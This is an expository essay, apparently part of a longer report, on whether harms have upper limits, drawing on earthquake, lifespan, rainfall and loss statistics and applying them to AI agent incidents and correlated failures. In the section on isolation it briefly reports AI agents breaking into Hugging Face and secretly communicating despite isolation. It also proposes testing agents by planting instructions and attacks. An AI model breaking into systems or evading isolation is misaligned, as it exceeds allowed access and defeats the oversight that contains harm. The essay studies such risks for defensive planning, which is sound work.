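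The test needs much longer records where earthquakes are rarer. Holschneider and colleagues considered eight zones in and around northwestern Switzerland, a region with four nuclear power plants. An earlier hazard study had given a range of possible maximum magnitudes for each zone. Seismologists would need between 327 and 3,734 years of data, depending on the zone and the comparison, to distinguish the lowest maximum from the highest, or from no limit, with both error rates at 5%. In the central Alps, the lowest proposed maximum is magnitude 6.5. If there were no limit, a larger earthquake would happen there about every 111 years, and the test needs about three such intervals, or 327 years, in line with the rule of three.

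A distribution that declines gradually near the top instead of stopping abruptly has the same problem. The point where the decline begins affects only the largest few events, so there is little data to estimate it from.

### The same test for financial losses

For losses that follow a power law with no cap, the probability that n losses above u all stay below a proposed cap c is

[1 − (u/c)^α]^n

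Suppose α is 1, u is $1 million and the proposed cap is $1 billion. Without a cap, one loss in 1,000 would exceed $1 billion, so there is a 61% chance that 500 losses would all fall below it. Observing 500 losses below $1 billion is therefore hardly any evidence that the cap exists. Reducing that chance to 5% requires about 3,000 losses, which would take 30 years to collect at a hundred losses a year.

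| α | Share of uncapped losses above $1 billion | Chance that 500 uncapped losses all stay below it | Losses needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 126 | 2% | 376 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 3,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 98% | 95,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 99.95% | 3 million |

*All losses exceed $1 million.*

A cap is easier to detect when the tail is heavier, because an uncapped process would exceed it sooner. The cap also matters more to the mean when the tail is heavier. With α at 1.5, losses above $1 billion would contribute only about 3% of the mean even without a cap.

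These figures assume that the analyst knows α. If the analyst had to estimate it from the 500 losses and got 1, the 95% interval would run from about 0.91 to 1.09, and the 61% could be anywhere from 40% to 76%. The figures also assume complete reporting. If companies hid half of all losses above $1 billion, the analyst would need about twice as many losses. They also require the process to stay the same for 30 years, which is hard to believe of AI.

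Even 3,000 losses below $1 billion would not show that the cap is $1 billion. A process with a cap of $2 billion would produce such a record 22% of the time, and one with a cap of $10 billion would produce it 7% of the time. An analyst would have fairly good evidence that a cap exists but could say little about its size.

### When a limit does show in the data

A cap on harm becomes visible once a record contains enough events. *Understanding Heavy Tails in a Bounded World* (Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky, 2010) classifies caps by how many events in a record we would expect to exceed the cap if it were not there. The truncation is "soft" if this number shrinks towards zero as the record grows and the cap rises with it. The total of all the events then behaves as if there were no cap. The truncation is "hard" if the number grows without limit, and the distribution of the total then approaches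 a bell curve, as it would for thin-tailed events.

In the example with α = 1, the expected number is 0.5 for 500 losses, 3 for 3,000 and 50 for 50,000. If the cap were an insurer's policy limit, the record of 50,000 losses would contain about fifty payments of exactly $1 billion, which would be easy to notice. The cap on toxicity scores was visible in a similar way in Zhou's experiments, where scores piled up just below 1. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky developed statistical tests to distinguish soft from hard truncation and tried them on two computer-network data sets.

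This approach suits computer networks, which produce huge amounts of data cheaply. It suits serious harm poorly, because society would have to suffer many disasters that each killed almost 10,000 people before the data could show a cap at 10,000 deaths.

The worldwide earthquake record may soon contain enough data to show that magnitude has an upper limit. In *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution*, Corral and Serra (2019) studied 7,585 earthquakes of magnitude 5.75 or more from 1977 to mid-2012, the largest of magnitude 9.1. Under a truncated power law, the 95% range for the maximum magnitude was 9.1 to infinity. By the end of 2017, with no larger earthquake, the range had narrowed to 9.1 to 10.8. The ranges under two other models also went from infinite to finite, with upper ends of 10.2 and 11.2.

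The data had changed less than this suggests. By the formula above, an uncapped process had about a 3.8% chance of producing no earthquake above magnitude 9.1 by mid-2012 and about a 2.3% chance by the end of 2017. The 2.5% cutoff that Corral and Serra used falls between these two figures. The finite range is also wide, since an earthquake of magnitude 10.8 would release about 350 times as much energy as one of 9.1.

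Future earthquakes could narrow the range or make it infinite again. Corral and Serra calculated what the truncated power law would imply in 2047 and 2097.

| Largest earthquake since 1977 | Range for the maximum in 2047 | Range for the maximum in 2097 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | 9.1–9.5 | 9.1–9.3 |
| 9.3 | 9.3–10.3 | 9.3–9.6 |
| 9.5 | 9.5–infinity | 9.5–10.3 |

An earthquake of magnitude 9.5 struck Chile in 1960, before this record began. That is above the range of 9.1 to 9.3 that would follow from 120 years without an earthquake above 9.1. Corral and Serra therefore consider such a quiet century implausible, but they could make this check only because they knew of an earthquake outside their data.

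They still expect the range to be much narrower by the end of this century. Gert Zöller had estimated that one version of the model would need more than 200,000 years of data. Corral and Serra object that his calculation kept the largest recorded earthquake at its present size however long the record became. Their objection seems right, so the prospects for narrowing the range for global earthquakes are fairly good. Seismologists record more than 200 large earthquakes a year and have good reason to think that the process that produces them will be much the same in 2097.

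Other assumptions make a different kind of test possible. *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* (Aliakbarpour, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that no finite sample can distinguish heavy from light tails without assumptions. It assumes that larger values are always less common than smaller ones and that the distribution is smooth except perhaps at its far end. Its algorithm uses the hazard rate, which is the density of losses at a given size divided by the share of losses at least that large. The paper defines a tail as light if this rate never falls, and as heavy if the rate falls with at least a minimum speed over a range that contains at least a minimum share of the losses.

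With enough data, the algorithm can distinguish a light tail from a heavy one with 90% reliability. But if the minimum share is 1%, the guarantee does not cover a tail that becomes heavy only for the largest one in 10,000 losses. The test also cannot show that losses have an upper limit, because the exponential distribution counts as light-tailed and has no upper limit.

### A finite limit for Groningen

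The most encouraging example is probably Groningen. Beirlant and colleagues estimated the maximum earthquake magnitude there from 250 earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more that gas extraction caused between 1986 and 2016. Their nine methods gave estimates from 3.61 to 3.80, close to the largest earthquake so far. Four of the methods also gave a 90% upper limit, and the highest of these was 4.50.

The data also gave some direct evidence of a limit. On a graph, the largest magnitudes fell below the line that an exponential distribution would follow. Statistical tests rejected a distribution with no upper limit at the 10% level, but only when they included at least about the 75 largest earthquakes. With fewer, there was too little data to tell.

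Beirlant and colleagues chose 90% confidence because one of the four upper limits for Groningen becomes infinite at confidence levels above about 94%. That limit comes from the same formula that Holschneider and colleagues used for Japan. At the more usual 95% confidence, the formula would have given no finite limit for Groningen.

In a further test on simulated earthquakes with known maximums, the upper limits were too low more often than they should have been, and the problem grew worse as the true maximum rose. When the true maximum was magnitude 4.5, eight of the nine methods gave estimates that were too low on average. The methods therefore become less reliable the further the largest recorded event falls below the true maximum.

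A larger danger is that future earthquakes may have a different cause. Gas extraction might set off an earthquake on a natural fault outside the field. Experts who met in 2016 found no evidence that this could happen in Groningen, but thought such an earthquake could reach magnitude 7.25 at most. An earthquake of that size would release about 150,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 3.8. If one Groningen earthquake in 10,000 were of this kind, there would be a 97.5% chance of seeing none among 250. If none were seen, all nine methods would give the same estimates they gave here. The experts have therefore described a real mechanism that could have the same effect as the hypothetical trillion-dollar loss added to the first example.

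### Asking about a fixed period instead

Some seismologists think it is a mistake to estimate the largest earthquake that could ever occur. *Estimation of the maximum magnitude* (Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl, 2011) proposes instead estimating the largest earthquake expected in a fixed period, such as the lifetime of a building.

Pisarenko, Sornette and Rodkin (2009), in *Distribution of Maximum Earthquake Magnitudes in Future Time Intervals*, used Japanese earthquakes from 1923 to 2007 to estimate the absolute maximum magnitude and the magnitude that the largest earthquake of the next ten years had a 10% chance of exceeding. They estimated the absolute maximum at 9.57 ± 0.86 and the ten-year figure at 8.34 ± 0.32, a margin of error less than half as wide. The ten-year figure also depended less on the choice of threshold. As they moved the threshold from 6.05 to 6.45, their estimates of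 the absolute maximum ranged from 9.11 to 17.87, while the ten-year figure stayed between 8.24 and 8.73.

A stable estimate can still be too low. The Tohoku earthquake, at magnitude 9.0, struck less than four years into the ten-year period. The comparison is rough because the forecast used the Japanese agency's own magnitude scale, and one larger earthquake doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since it gave a 10% chance of one. But a sea wall designed for 8.34 plus the margin of error would have been too low.

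The same approach works for losses if the period is short. Suppose again that α is 1 and that a hundred losses a year exceed $1 million. The next table gives the median size of the largest loss, with and without a cap of $1 billion.

| Period | Median largest loss with the cap | Median largest loss without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $127 million | $145 million |
| 10 years | $590 million | $1.4 billion |
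| 100 years | $935 million | $14 billion |

A government that wants to know whether a technology will ever cause a catastrophe has to consider whether harm has a cap, because over a century the cap changes the answer by a factor of 15. An insurer that renews its contracts every year could almost ignore the cap, though for AI its yearly forecast would still have to allow for changes in use and severity.

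Pisarenko and his co-authors considered only distributions that have a maximum, so their estimate of 9.57 is not evidence that one exists. Other methods make the same assumption less visibly. For Japan's 180 earthquakes, a standard formula gives a 93% probability that the maximum is finite and leaves the other 7% at infinity. *Consideration of prior information* (Raschke, 2018) describes a method that removes the infinite part and scales the rest up to 100%. For Japan, this lowers the 95% upper limit from infinity to about 9.8 without any new data.

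Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior distribution of plausible maximums. Raschke explains that as the prior becomes less specific, the estimated maximum grows towards infinity instead of settling on a value determined by the data.

### The longest possible life

Researchers who study human lifespans have far more data than those who study AI incidents, yet they disagree about whether lifespan has an upper limit. In 2019 Jesson Einmahl, John Einmahl and Laurens de Haan analysed the ages of about 285,000 Dutch people who had died at 92 or older, and found strong evidence of a limit for both men and women. In 2017 Holger Rootzén and Dmitrii Zholud had analysed people from several countries who had lived past 110, and found no limit. These people had about a 47% chance of surviving each further year, whatever their age. A constant chance of survival implies an exponential tail, with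 ξ at zero and no endpoint.

Both teams are experts in extreme value theory. John Einmahl also worked on the Groningen study, and de Haan co-wrote *Residual Life Time at Great Age*. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of threshold. Between 92 and about 105, the risk of death rises steadily with age, so a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to these ages has a negative ξ and therefore an endpoint. At the highest ages, the risk seems to level off, so a distribution fitted only to those ages has no endpoint.

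A risk of death that rises with age does not by itself imply a limit on lifespan. If the risk rises by 10% with every year of age, forever, very high ages become extremely unlikely but never impossible. Yet a generalized Pareto distribution that matches the level and slope of this risk at a threshold age of 100 has an endpoint at about 110. Raising the threshold to 110 moves this apparent limit to about 120.

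In 2021 Rootzén and Zholud, with Belzile and Davison, analysed Italian and French records of very old people. A constant risk of death after age 108 fitted the data well, but the data were also consistent with a risk that keeps rising. The four researchers considered a limit on human lifespan below 130 years implausible. Data can support this kind of one-sided conclusion, which excludes low limits but leaves open whether there is a higher one.

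The dispute over whether lifespans have a limit matters little in practice. At a 47% chance of surviving each year, only about one 110-year-old in 1,900 would reach 120, and one in 3.6 million would reach 130, so a limit at 130 would change almost nothing. But for a harm with α below 1, the limit determines the mean. Whether a limit exists therefore matters most for very heavy tails, where extrapolation is also most dangerous.

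### Which assumption produces each limit

Each positive result relies on an assumption that excludes a rare, much larger event of a different kind.

| Result | Assumption it depends on |
|---|---|
| The largest earthquake worldwide is at most magnitude 10.8 (Corral and Serra) | One power law describes all large earthquakes up to the cap, and their average rate stays constant |
| The largest Groningen earthquake is at most 4.5, with 90% confidence (Beirlant and colleagues) | Future earthquakes have the same causes as the 250 on record |
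| The largest Japanese earthquake is about 9.6 (Pisarenko and colleagues) | A finite maximum exists |
| A sample can distinguish heavy from light tails (Aliakbarpour and colleagues) | The distribution is smooth and always decreasing, and any heavy part contains a minimum share of events |
| Human life has an upper limit (the Dutch study) | The pattern of deaths from the early nineties onwards continues beyond the oldest ages on record |

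Some of these assumptions are much better supported than others. Geologists can study the faults under Groningen, and people have been dying of old age in much the same way for a long time. An analyst who fitted a capped power law to AI incidents would have to assume that the next generation of systems will fail in the same ways as the last, and no number of past incidents can justify that. The analyst would need other evidence, such as knowledge of how a particular harm happens and what would stop it from growing.

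## Limits inferred from how a harm works

The way a harm happens can sometimes limit its size, just as the terms of a policy limit what an insurer can pay. If a company uses an AI agent to issue refunds, and its bank blocks any refund above $500, no single refund can cost more than $500, whatever the agent does.

### What the argument has to establish

Limiting the loss from a whole incident requires a limit on the number of refunds as well as on the size of each. Suppose the agent can issue 200 refunds an hour, each up to $500, and an employee checks the account every 24 hours. The agent can then pay out at most $500 × 200 × 24, or $2.4 million, before someone steps in. This limit holds only if the fault can't spread to other agents and nothing makes many agents fail at once.

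| What must be true | In the refund example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Each case has a maximum loss | The bank blocks refunds above $500 | Attempt larger refunds, and look for losses other than the refund itself |
| Someone intervenes after a maximum number of cases | An employee checks the account every 24 hours | Introduce a fault without warning and time the response |
| One case does not cause others | A faulty agent can't instruct or alter other agents | Plant a harmless instruction in one agent and count how many others carry it out |
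| No common cause makes many cases fail together | Other agents don't have the same fault | List the models, cloud services and software they share, and try the same attack on all of them |

A maximum loss per case is easiest to verify when something other than the AI enforces it. But it covers only the kind of loss it was designed for, so the bank's cap doesn't limit the damage if the agent leaks customers' card numbers.

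Intervention is a less dependable limit, because a drill measures a typical response time and the limit depends on the slowest one. Trout and colleagues warn that agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong results while appearing healthy. If each daily check independently has a 50% chance of missing the fault, about one fault in 1,000 will go undetected through ten checks and cost more than $24 million. The loss then has a thin tail but no maximum. If the employee misses the same fault every day for the same reason, the tail is no longer thin.

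Isolation between agents also needs testing. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes.

### When one case causes others

The standard model of spread is the branching process. Francis Galton and Henry Watson used it in the 1870s to study how families die out, and physicists at Los Alamos later applied it to nuclear chain reactions. Corral and Font-Clos (2012) derive its main properties in *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*.

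One case causes a random number of others, each of those causes more in the same way, and so on. Let R be the average number that each case causes. The first case causes R others on average, those cause R² between them, and the mean size of the whole outbreak is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

provided R is below 1. The mean is 10 cases at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99.

Individual outbreaks vary enormously around that mean. For large s, the probability of an outbreak of exactly s cases is roughly proportional to

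s^(−3/2) × e^(−s/c)

The first factor is a power law with a tail exponent α of 1/2, which on its own would have an infinite mean. The second is an exponential cutoff that makes outbreaks much larger than c very rare. If the number of new cases each case causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, c is about 190 at R = 0.9 and 20,000 at R = 0.99. Halving the distance between R and 1 makes c roughly four times as large, and at R = 1 the cutoff vanishes.

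Above 1, an outbreak may never stop. It dies out only if every case that the first one causes starts a chain that dies out. With Poisson numbers, the probability q of dying out is therefore the smallest solution of

q = e^(−R(1−q))

At R = 1.5, q is about 42%, which leaves a 58% chance that the outbreak never stops.

| R | Mean outbreak size | Chance of more than 1,000 cases | Chance of never stopping |
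|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Practically zero | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 in 60 | 0 |
| 1.1 | Infinite | 18% | 18% |
| 1.5 | Infinite | 58% | 58% |

*Poisson numbers of new cases.*

In practice, an outbreak that "never" ends continues until it runs out of targets or somebody stops it. The number of connected systems then determines the worst case, and that number cannot be estimated from the sizes of earlier, smaller outbreaks.

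Suppose a company has recorded 100 outbreaks of some fault among its agents while R, the average number of new cases each case causes, was 0.9. There is a 99.9% chance that none of them exceeded 1,000 cases. If an update then gives the agents wider access and raises R to 1.1, nearly one outbreak in five will grow until something outside the model stops it. The old record was accurate, but it was collected while R was below 1, the threshold above which outbreaks can keep growing.

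### Estimating R from outbreaks that died out

We can estimate R without seeing a large outbreak. The mean outbreak size is 1/(1 − R), so an average of ten cases implies an R of 0.9. If the number of new cases caused by each case follows a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval from 100 complete outbreaks runs from about 0.84 to 0.96. With 20 outbreaks it runs from about 0.77 to 1.03, so we could not rule out an R of 1 or more.

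Epidemiologists use a more elaborate version of this method. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R₀ and Transmission Heterogeneity*, apply it to "stuttering chains", the short runs of infection that occur when a disease enters a population from outside and then dies out. A related method groups patients whose infections have identical genetic sequences. *Estimating the reproduction number and transmission heterogeneity* tested it on simulated data and found that it worked only when R was below a certain threshold.

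A record that contains only finished outbreaks can also be misleading. If the number of new cases each case causes follows a Poisson distribution, outbreaks that die out at R = 1.1 have the same size distribution as outbreaks at R = 0.91. The chance that ten outbreaks in a row die out at R = 1.1 is about one in seven, and an analyst who saw only those ten would probably conclude that R was safely below 1.

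The danger is even easier to miss when a few cases cause many others and most cause none. Corral and Font-Clos show that when R is just above 1, the chance that an outbreak never stops is about 2(R − 1)/σ², where σ² is the variance of the number of new cases that each case causes. For a Poisson distribution near R = 1, σ² is about 1. If σ² is 10, only about 2% of outbreaks at R = 1.1 never stop, and the chance that 20 in a row all die out is about two in three.

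Monkeypox, now called mpox, was for decades a disease whose outbreaks always ended by themselves. In what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, R was about 0.32 in 1980–84, which implies an average outbreak of 1.5 cases. A record of outbreak sizes from those years would have made the disease look harmless. Grant, Nguyen and Breban (2020), in *Modelling human-to-human transmission of monkeypox*, asked why R was so low. Their answer was smallpox vaccination, which gives about 85% protection against monkeypox and had reached nearly everyone in the country before it stopped in 1980. If 85% of people were immune and R was still 0.32, then in a population with no immunity it would be

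0.32 / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 2.13

By 2011–12, immunity in the country had fallen to about 60%, and Grant and colleagues put R at 0.85. In countries where people are rarely exposed to related viruses, they estimated that R might already be between 1.10 and 2.40.

In 2022 mpox spread around the world and caused more than 87,000 cases within a year, according to *Modeling the 2022 mpox outbreak with a mechanistic network model*. Grant and colleagues had correctly identified the change that would remove the limit, but they were less accurate about how it would happen. Their model assumed that people mix evenly, while the 2022 outbreak spread mainly through sexual networks. They had also expected strict isolation of patients to make an epidemic from an imported case unlikely.

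AI incidents may also have stayed small because of protections that people could later remove. If today's agents cause little damage mainly because their owners restrict what they can access, the record reflects those restrictions more than the damage the agents could do without them.

### Thresholds and heavy tails

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models thresholds more generally. Some property of an AI system or its surroundings, such as the amount of computing power or the intensity of attacks, varies at random. The system stays in a safe state with zero or small losses while the property is below a critical value, but jumps to a different state, where the loss may be huge, once the property exceeds it. Perrier argues that the probability of a very large loss is then closely tied to the probability of crossing the threshold, and suggests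 monitoring the property and keeping it well away from the critical value.

The model contains no AI data, and a threshold alone does not produce a heavy tail. Perrier's theorem assumes that the largest losses happen just past the threshold, but in the worked example the loss grows with distance from it. A loss that grows this way has a heavy tail only if the distance can be very large, and if the distance has a maximum, so does the loss. The loss could instead grow without limit as the distance shrinks to zero. If it grows as 1/distance^m, even a property that follows a bell curve will produce a power law, with α = 1/m.

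The branching process has a threshold like this at R = 1. As R rises toward 1, the mean outbreak size grows without limit. Suppose R differs between outbreaks and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The average R is 0.5, and outbreaks with that R have a mean size of 2. But the mean over all outbreaks is infinite, because in a few of them R is extremely close to 1. If a safeguard keeps R from exceeding 0.99, the mean falls to about 4.7. This supports Perrier's advice to stay away from the threshold, and in this case we know that R is the quantity to measure.

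R may also drift towards 1. Corral and Font-Clos describe a model in which R rises slightly whenever an outbreak dies out early and falls after one that spreads widely. The process settles near R = 1, where the power law has no cutoff. Something similar could happen if companies gave their AI agents more access after quiet periods and took some away after bad ones. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to relax a safeguard just because recent incidents have been small.

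### Failures with a common cause

Cases that depend on the same faulty part can fail together even if none causes another. Suppose 10,000 companies each run an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $100,000. If the failures are independent, we should expect about ten a year. More than 25 failures, with total losses above $2.5 million, would occur in fewer than one year in 10,000.

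Suppose that a tenth of each company's risk comes from flaws that hit every customer of its AI provider at once. A provider that serves 2,700 of the companies then has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $270 million loss. The expected total loss is still $1 million a year. In an ordinary year the companies report nine failures instead of ten, and no one would notice that difference in a decade of data.

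The assumption about market share is realistic, since three companies provide the models for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Three cloud companies also supply roughly 60% of the computing that agents run on. Shared software creates the same risk. For example, researchers found a weakness that could expose sensitive customer data in every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce. A court ruling can also be a common cause, because it can make thousands of companies liable for the same behaviour at once.

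Trout and colleagues point out that each provider runs several kinds of model, which fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Security researchers found most of the documented weaknesses before anyone had exploited them on a large scale. A backup is a good defence against an outage, but it helps much less when a model gives wrong answers without anyone noticing, because nobody knows to switch.

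Using several providers would also achieve little if their models made the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Although the models came from three different companies, the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

These correlations are weaker evidence of a common flaw than they appear. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each error would depend only on what happened. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline for independence and on which models and questions the researcher includes. Forecasting errors are also a poor substitute for accidents. It would be more useful to try the same attack on several providers' models and count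 how often it succeeds on all of them.

### The earthquake that seismologists had ruled out

Before 2011, most Japanese seismologists believed that no earthquake of magnitude 9 could happen off Tohoku, in north-eastern Japan. They relied on a physical argument as well as the historical record, a kind of record that Holschneider and colleagues later tested statistically. In *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, Stein, Geller and Liu (2012) explain where the physical argument went wrong.

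Off Tohoku, one tectonic plate slides beneath another. A 1980 analysis of such places found that magnitude 9 earthquakes happened only where the sinking plate was less than 80 million years old and moving faster than 50 millimetres a year. This seemed sensible because young plates are more buoyant and fast ones create more friction, so the plates should grip each other more tightly and release more energy when they slip. According to *Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck*, this model predicted a maximum magnitude in the low 8s off Tohoku.

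The government's hazard map also divided the fault into segments and assumed that a rupture would not spread from one to another. In the branching model of earthquakes that Corral and Font-Clos describe, the slip of one small patch of a fault may cause others to slip, and the earthquake's size depends on how far this spreads. On 11 March 2011 five segments broke together, releasing about 150 times as much energy as the magnitude 7.5 earthquake that officials had expected off one part of the coast. The tsunami went over sea walls 10 metres high, killed more than 19,000 people and did at least $200 billion of damage.

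Seismologists had derived the pattern behind the physical explanation from a short record, so the explanation was not an independent check on the record. Magnitude 9 earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, and instruments have measured them reliably only since about 1950. Seth Stein and Emile Okal wrote in Eos (2011) that seismologists had assumed the largest known earthquake in each place was the largest possible one. Kagan and Jackson (2013) note in *Tohoku earthquake* that this method of estimating the maximum has a well-known downward bias.

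Evidence against the limit was available years before the disaster. In 2004 an earthquake of magnitude 9.3 struck off Sumatra, where the model allowed about 8. Newer data on plate speeds no longer showed the pattern from 1980. Sediments left by ancient tsunamis showed that three large earthquakes had struck the Tohoku region in the past 3,000 years, and some villages had stone tablets warning people not to build below a certain height.

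Seismologists could also compare how far the plates had moved with how much of that movement known earthquakes explained. On the next trench to the north, recorded earthquakes accounted for only about a third of the motion. Seismologists had assumed that the rest happened smoothly, without earthquakes, until tsunami sediments there revealed much larger earthquakes than those recorded. Off Tohoku, satellite measurements showed strain building up faster than smooth sliding would allow. The hazard map did not reflect any of this in 2011.

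Trust in a limit can make the damage worse when the limit fails. The city of Kamaishi's $1.6 billion breakwater collapsed when the tsunami struck. The disaster killed 935 people there, many of whom could have escaped after the warnings but stayed because they believed they were safe.

### The most rain that could fall

For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed dams and nuclear plants around "probable maximum precipitation", which is in theory the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area in a given time. More than 16,000 high-hazard dams and 50 nuclear plants in the United States depend on such limits. The US National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) recommended abandoning the idea that the figure is a maximum.

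To calculate it, analysts take the most extreme storms on record and decide where else each could have happened. They then increase the rainfall to allow for wetter air. If a storm dropped 300 mm from air that held 40 mm of water, and the wettest air possible there holds 60 mm, they multiply 300 by 60/40 to get 450 mm.

The committee found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper limit, and storms had already exceeded some of the estimates. Models and observations did not support the assumption that rainfall rises in proportion to the water in the air. Analysts used judgement to decide where a storm could have happened, and that decision often affected the estimate more than anything else. Estimates for much of the eastern United States depend heavily on where analysts think one Pennsylvania storm of July 1942 could have struck. That storm dropped 780 mm in four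 and a half hours, a total measured in a mason jar. The method also ignored climate change and gave no margin of error.

The committee proposed redefining the figure as a depth of rain with an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any year, "for a specified climate period". It put the annual probability of exceeding current estimates at very roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. For 16,000 dams, 1 in 10,000 would mean roughly two catastrophic failures a year, and 1 in 10 million would mean about one every 600 years. Since rainfall records go back only decades or a century or so, the committee wants to estimate these probabilities by simulating storms in detailed climate models. Physics would still be central, but it would be used to estimate a probability instead of a maximum.

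Yet the old standard has worked well. The National Academies acknowledge that dams very rarely fail because a flood exceeds what they were designed for. A calculated "maximum" can be a good safety margin even if it isn't a real maximum, as long as nobody treats the chance of exceeding it as zero.

Testers can check some limits on AI harm by trying to exceed them, which nobody could have done for the limits on earthquakes and rain. A company can try to make its agent issue a refund of $501 and repeat the attempt after every update. If the bank blocks the payment each time, the company has good evidence for a limit on each refund, but none about whether the same fault could appear in a thousand other agents on the same day. Deliberate trials would be unacceptable for AI harms on the scale of the Tohoku disaster. Testers can still check individual safeguards and simulate some of the ways they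 might fail together, but a claimed limit remains unreliable if any assumption behind it is poorly tested.

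## Scenarios, expert judgement and the choice of prior

Governments and insurers have to plan for the worst case even when the records and an understanding of how the harm happens are not enough to determine how bad it could be. They use judgement to supply what is missing, and Bayesian statistics can show how much of the resulting estimate comes from that judgement.

### How the prior decides the tail

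A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about an unknown before seeing any data. The unknown might be the tail exponent α. Each recorded loss then shifts the distribution towards the values that make that loss more probable.

Suppose two analysts study losses above $1 million, and both assume that the losses follow a power law. The first usually works on ordinary business losses and expects an α of about 2. The second has studied cyber losses and expects an α of about 0.7. They are about equally confident, and they see the same losses, for which the best-fitting α is exactly 1.

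| Losses seen so far | First analyst's probability that the next one exceeds $1 billion | Second analyst's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,900 | 1 in 55 |
| 5 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 105 |
| 50 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 470 |
| 500 | 1 in 1,020 | 1 in 905 |

*Both priors are gamma distributions that carry as much weight as ten losses. Their means are 2 and 0.71.*

The analysts' estimates differ by a factor of 25 after five losses and nearly agree after 500. With only five large AI losses to study, an estimate would depend mostly on the choice of prior.

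### The dismal theorem

Uncertainty about a distribution also makes its tail heavier. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman based what he called a "dismal theorem" on this fact.

Suppose some quantity follows a bell curve, which has a thin tail. We know its mean but have to estimate its standard deviation from n observations. Our forecast should average over all the standard deviations consistent with the data. With a common choice of prior, the resulting forecast is a Student's t distribution, whose tail is a power law with α = n. After ten observations, the chance of a value more than five estimated standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3,700. If we knew the standard deviation, the chance would be 1 in 3.5 million.

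An α of 10 is fairly harmless unless the quantity is the logarithm of a loss. A log-normal distribution with known parameters always has a finite mean, but when we have to estimate the standard deviation in this way, the mean loss is infinite however many observations we have. This is because the loss grows exponentially with its logarithm, while the probability falls only as a power of that logarithm.

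If the median loss is $10,000 and the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 2, the mean loss is about $74,000. If we allow a 1 in 10,000 chance that the standard deviation is really 5, the mean rises to about $342,000. Most of the expected loss then comes from a possibility that we consider very unlikely but that a short record can't exclude.

Weitzman applied this to the value of protecting future generations. In his model, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. If the forecast of consumption is heavy-tailed, the model implies that society should give up almost everything it has to guard against collapse. Weitzman knew that something must cap the loss, but the amount society should give up then depends heavily on the cap.

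William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that uncertainty leads to this conclusion only if we treat total collapse as infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend almost all its income to remove even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a fatal asteroid strike, and no society does. If extinction is an enormous but finite loss, the expected loss is also finite, and it matters whether the probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in a trillion. We still have to estimate that probability with very little data.

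### Asking underwriters about disasters that haven't happened

The US government already makes insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical disasters. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, it asked them to suppose that a car bomb containing radioactive caesium went off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The request specified the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

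In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose doing this routinely for AI. They sort catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. One organisation would write a detailed scenario, such as one in which a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters would estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The organisation would publish the results and start on the next scenario, so that each round moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

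Separating the people who write the scenarios from the underwriters who assign the probabilities is meant to prevent exaggeration. Underwriters can more easily give a frightening scenario a probability close to zero if they did not help write it.

Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst misses by relying on observed events alone. For each imagined type of event, let λ be the underwriters' estimate of how often it happens and m their estimate of its mean loss. Let π be the chance that the analyst takes it into account anyway. The analyst's estimate of expected yearly losses then falls short by

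(1 − π) × λ × m

added up over all the imagined events. For an event that happens once in 50 years and costs $10 billion, with π at 20%, the shortfall is $160 million a year. The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary.

However, the formula measures the shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, which may be wrong. If they think the event happens ten times as often as it does, they will expect losses of $200 million a year when the true figure is $20 million, and an analyst who ignored the event would be closer. The result is a reason to consider imagined events, but it provides no evidence about how large the true risk is.

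The model assumes that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero, which nobody can check while the disasters are hypothetical. It also assumes that disasters arrive independently, although Carpenter and colleagues think that real attacks are more likely to come in bursts, for example after someone discovers a new weakness. Finally, it requires every type of event to have a finite mean loss. If α is 1 or less, the mean loss m is infinite, and the method cannot produce an estimate for the events that matter most.

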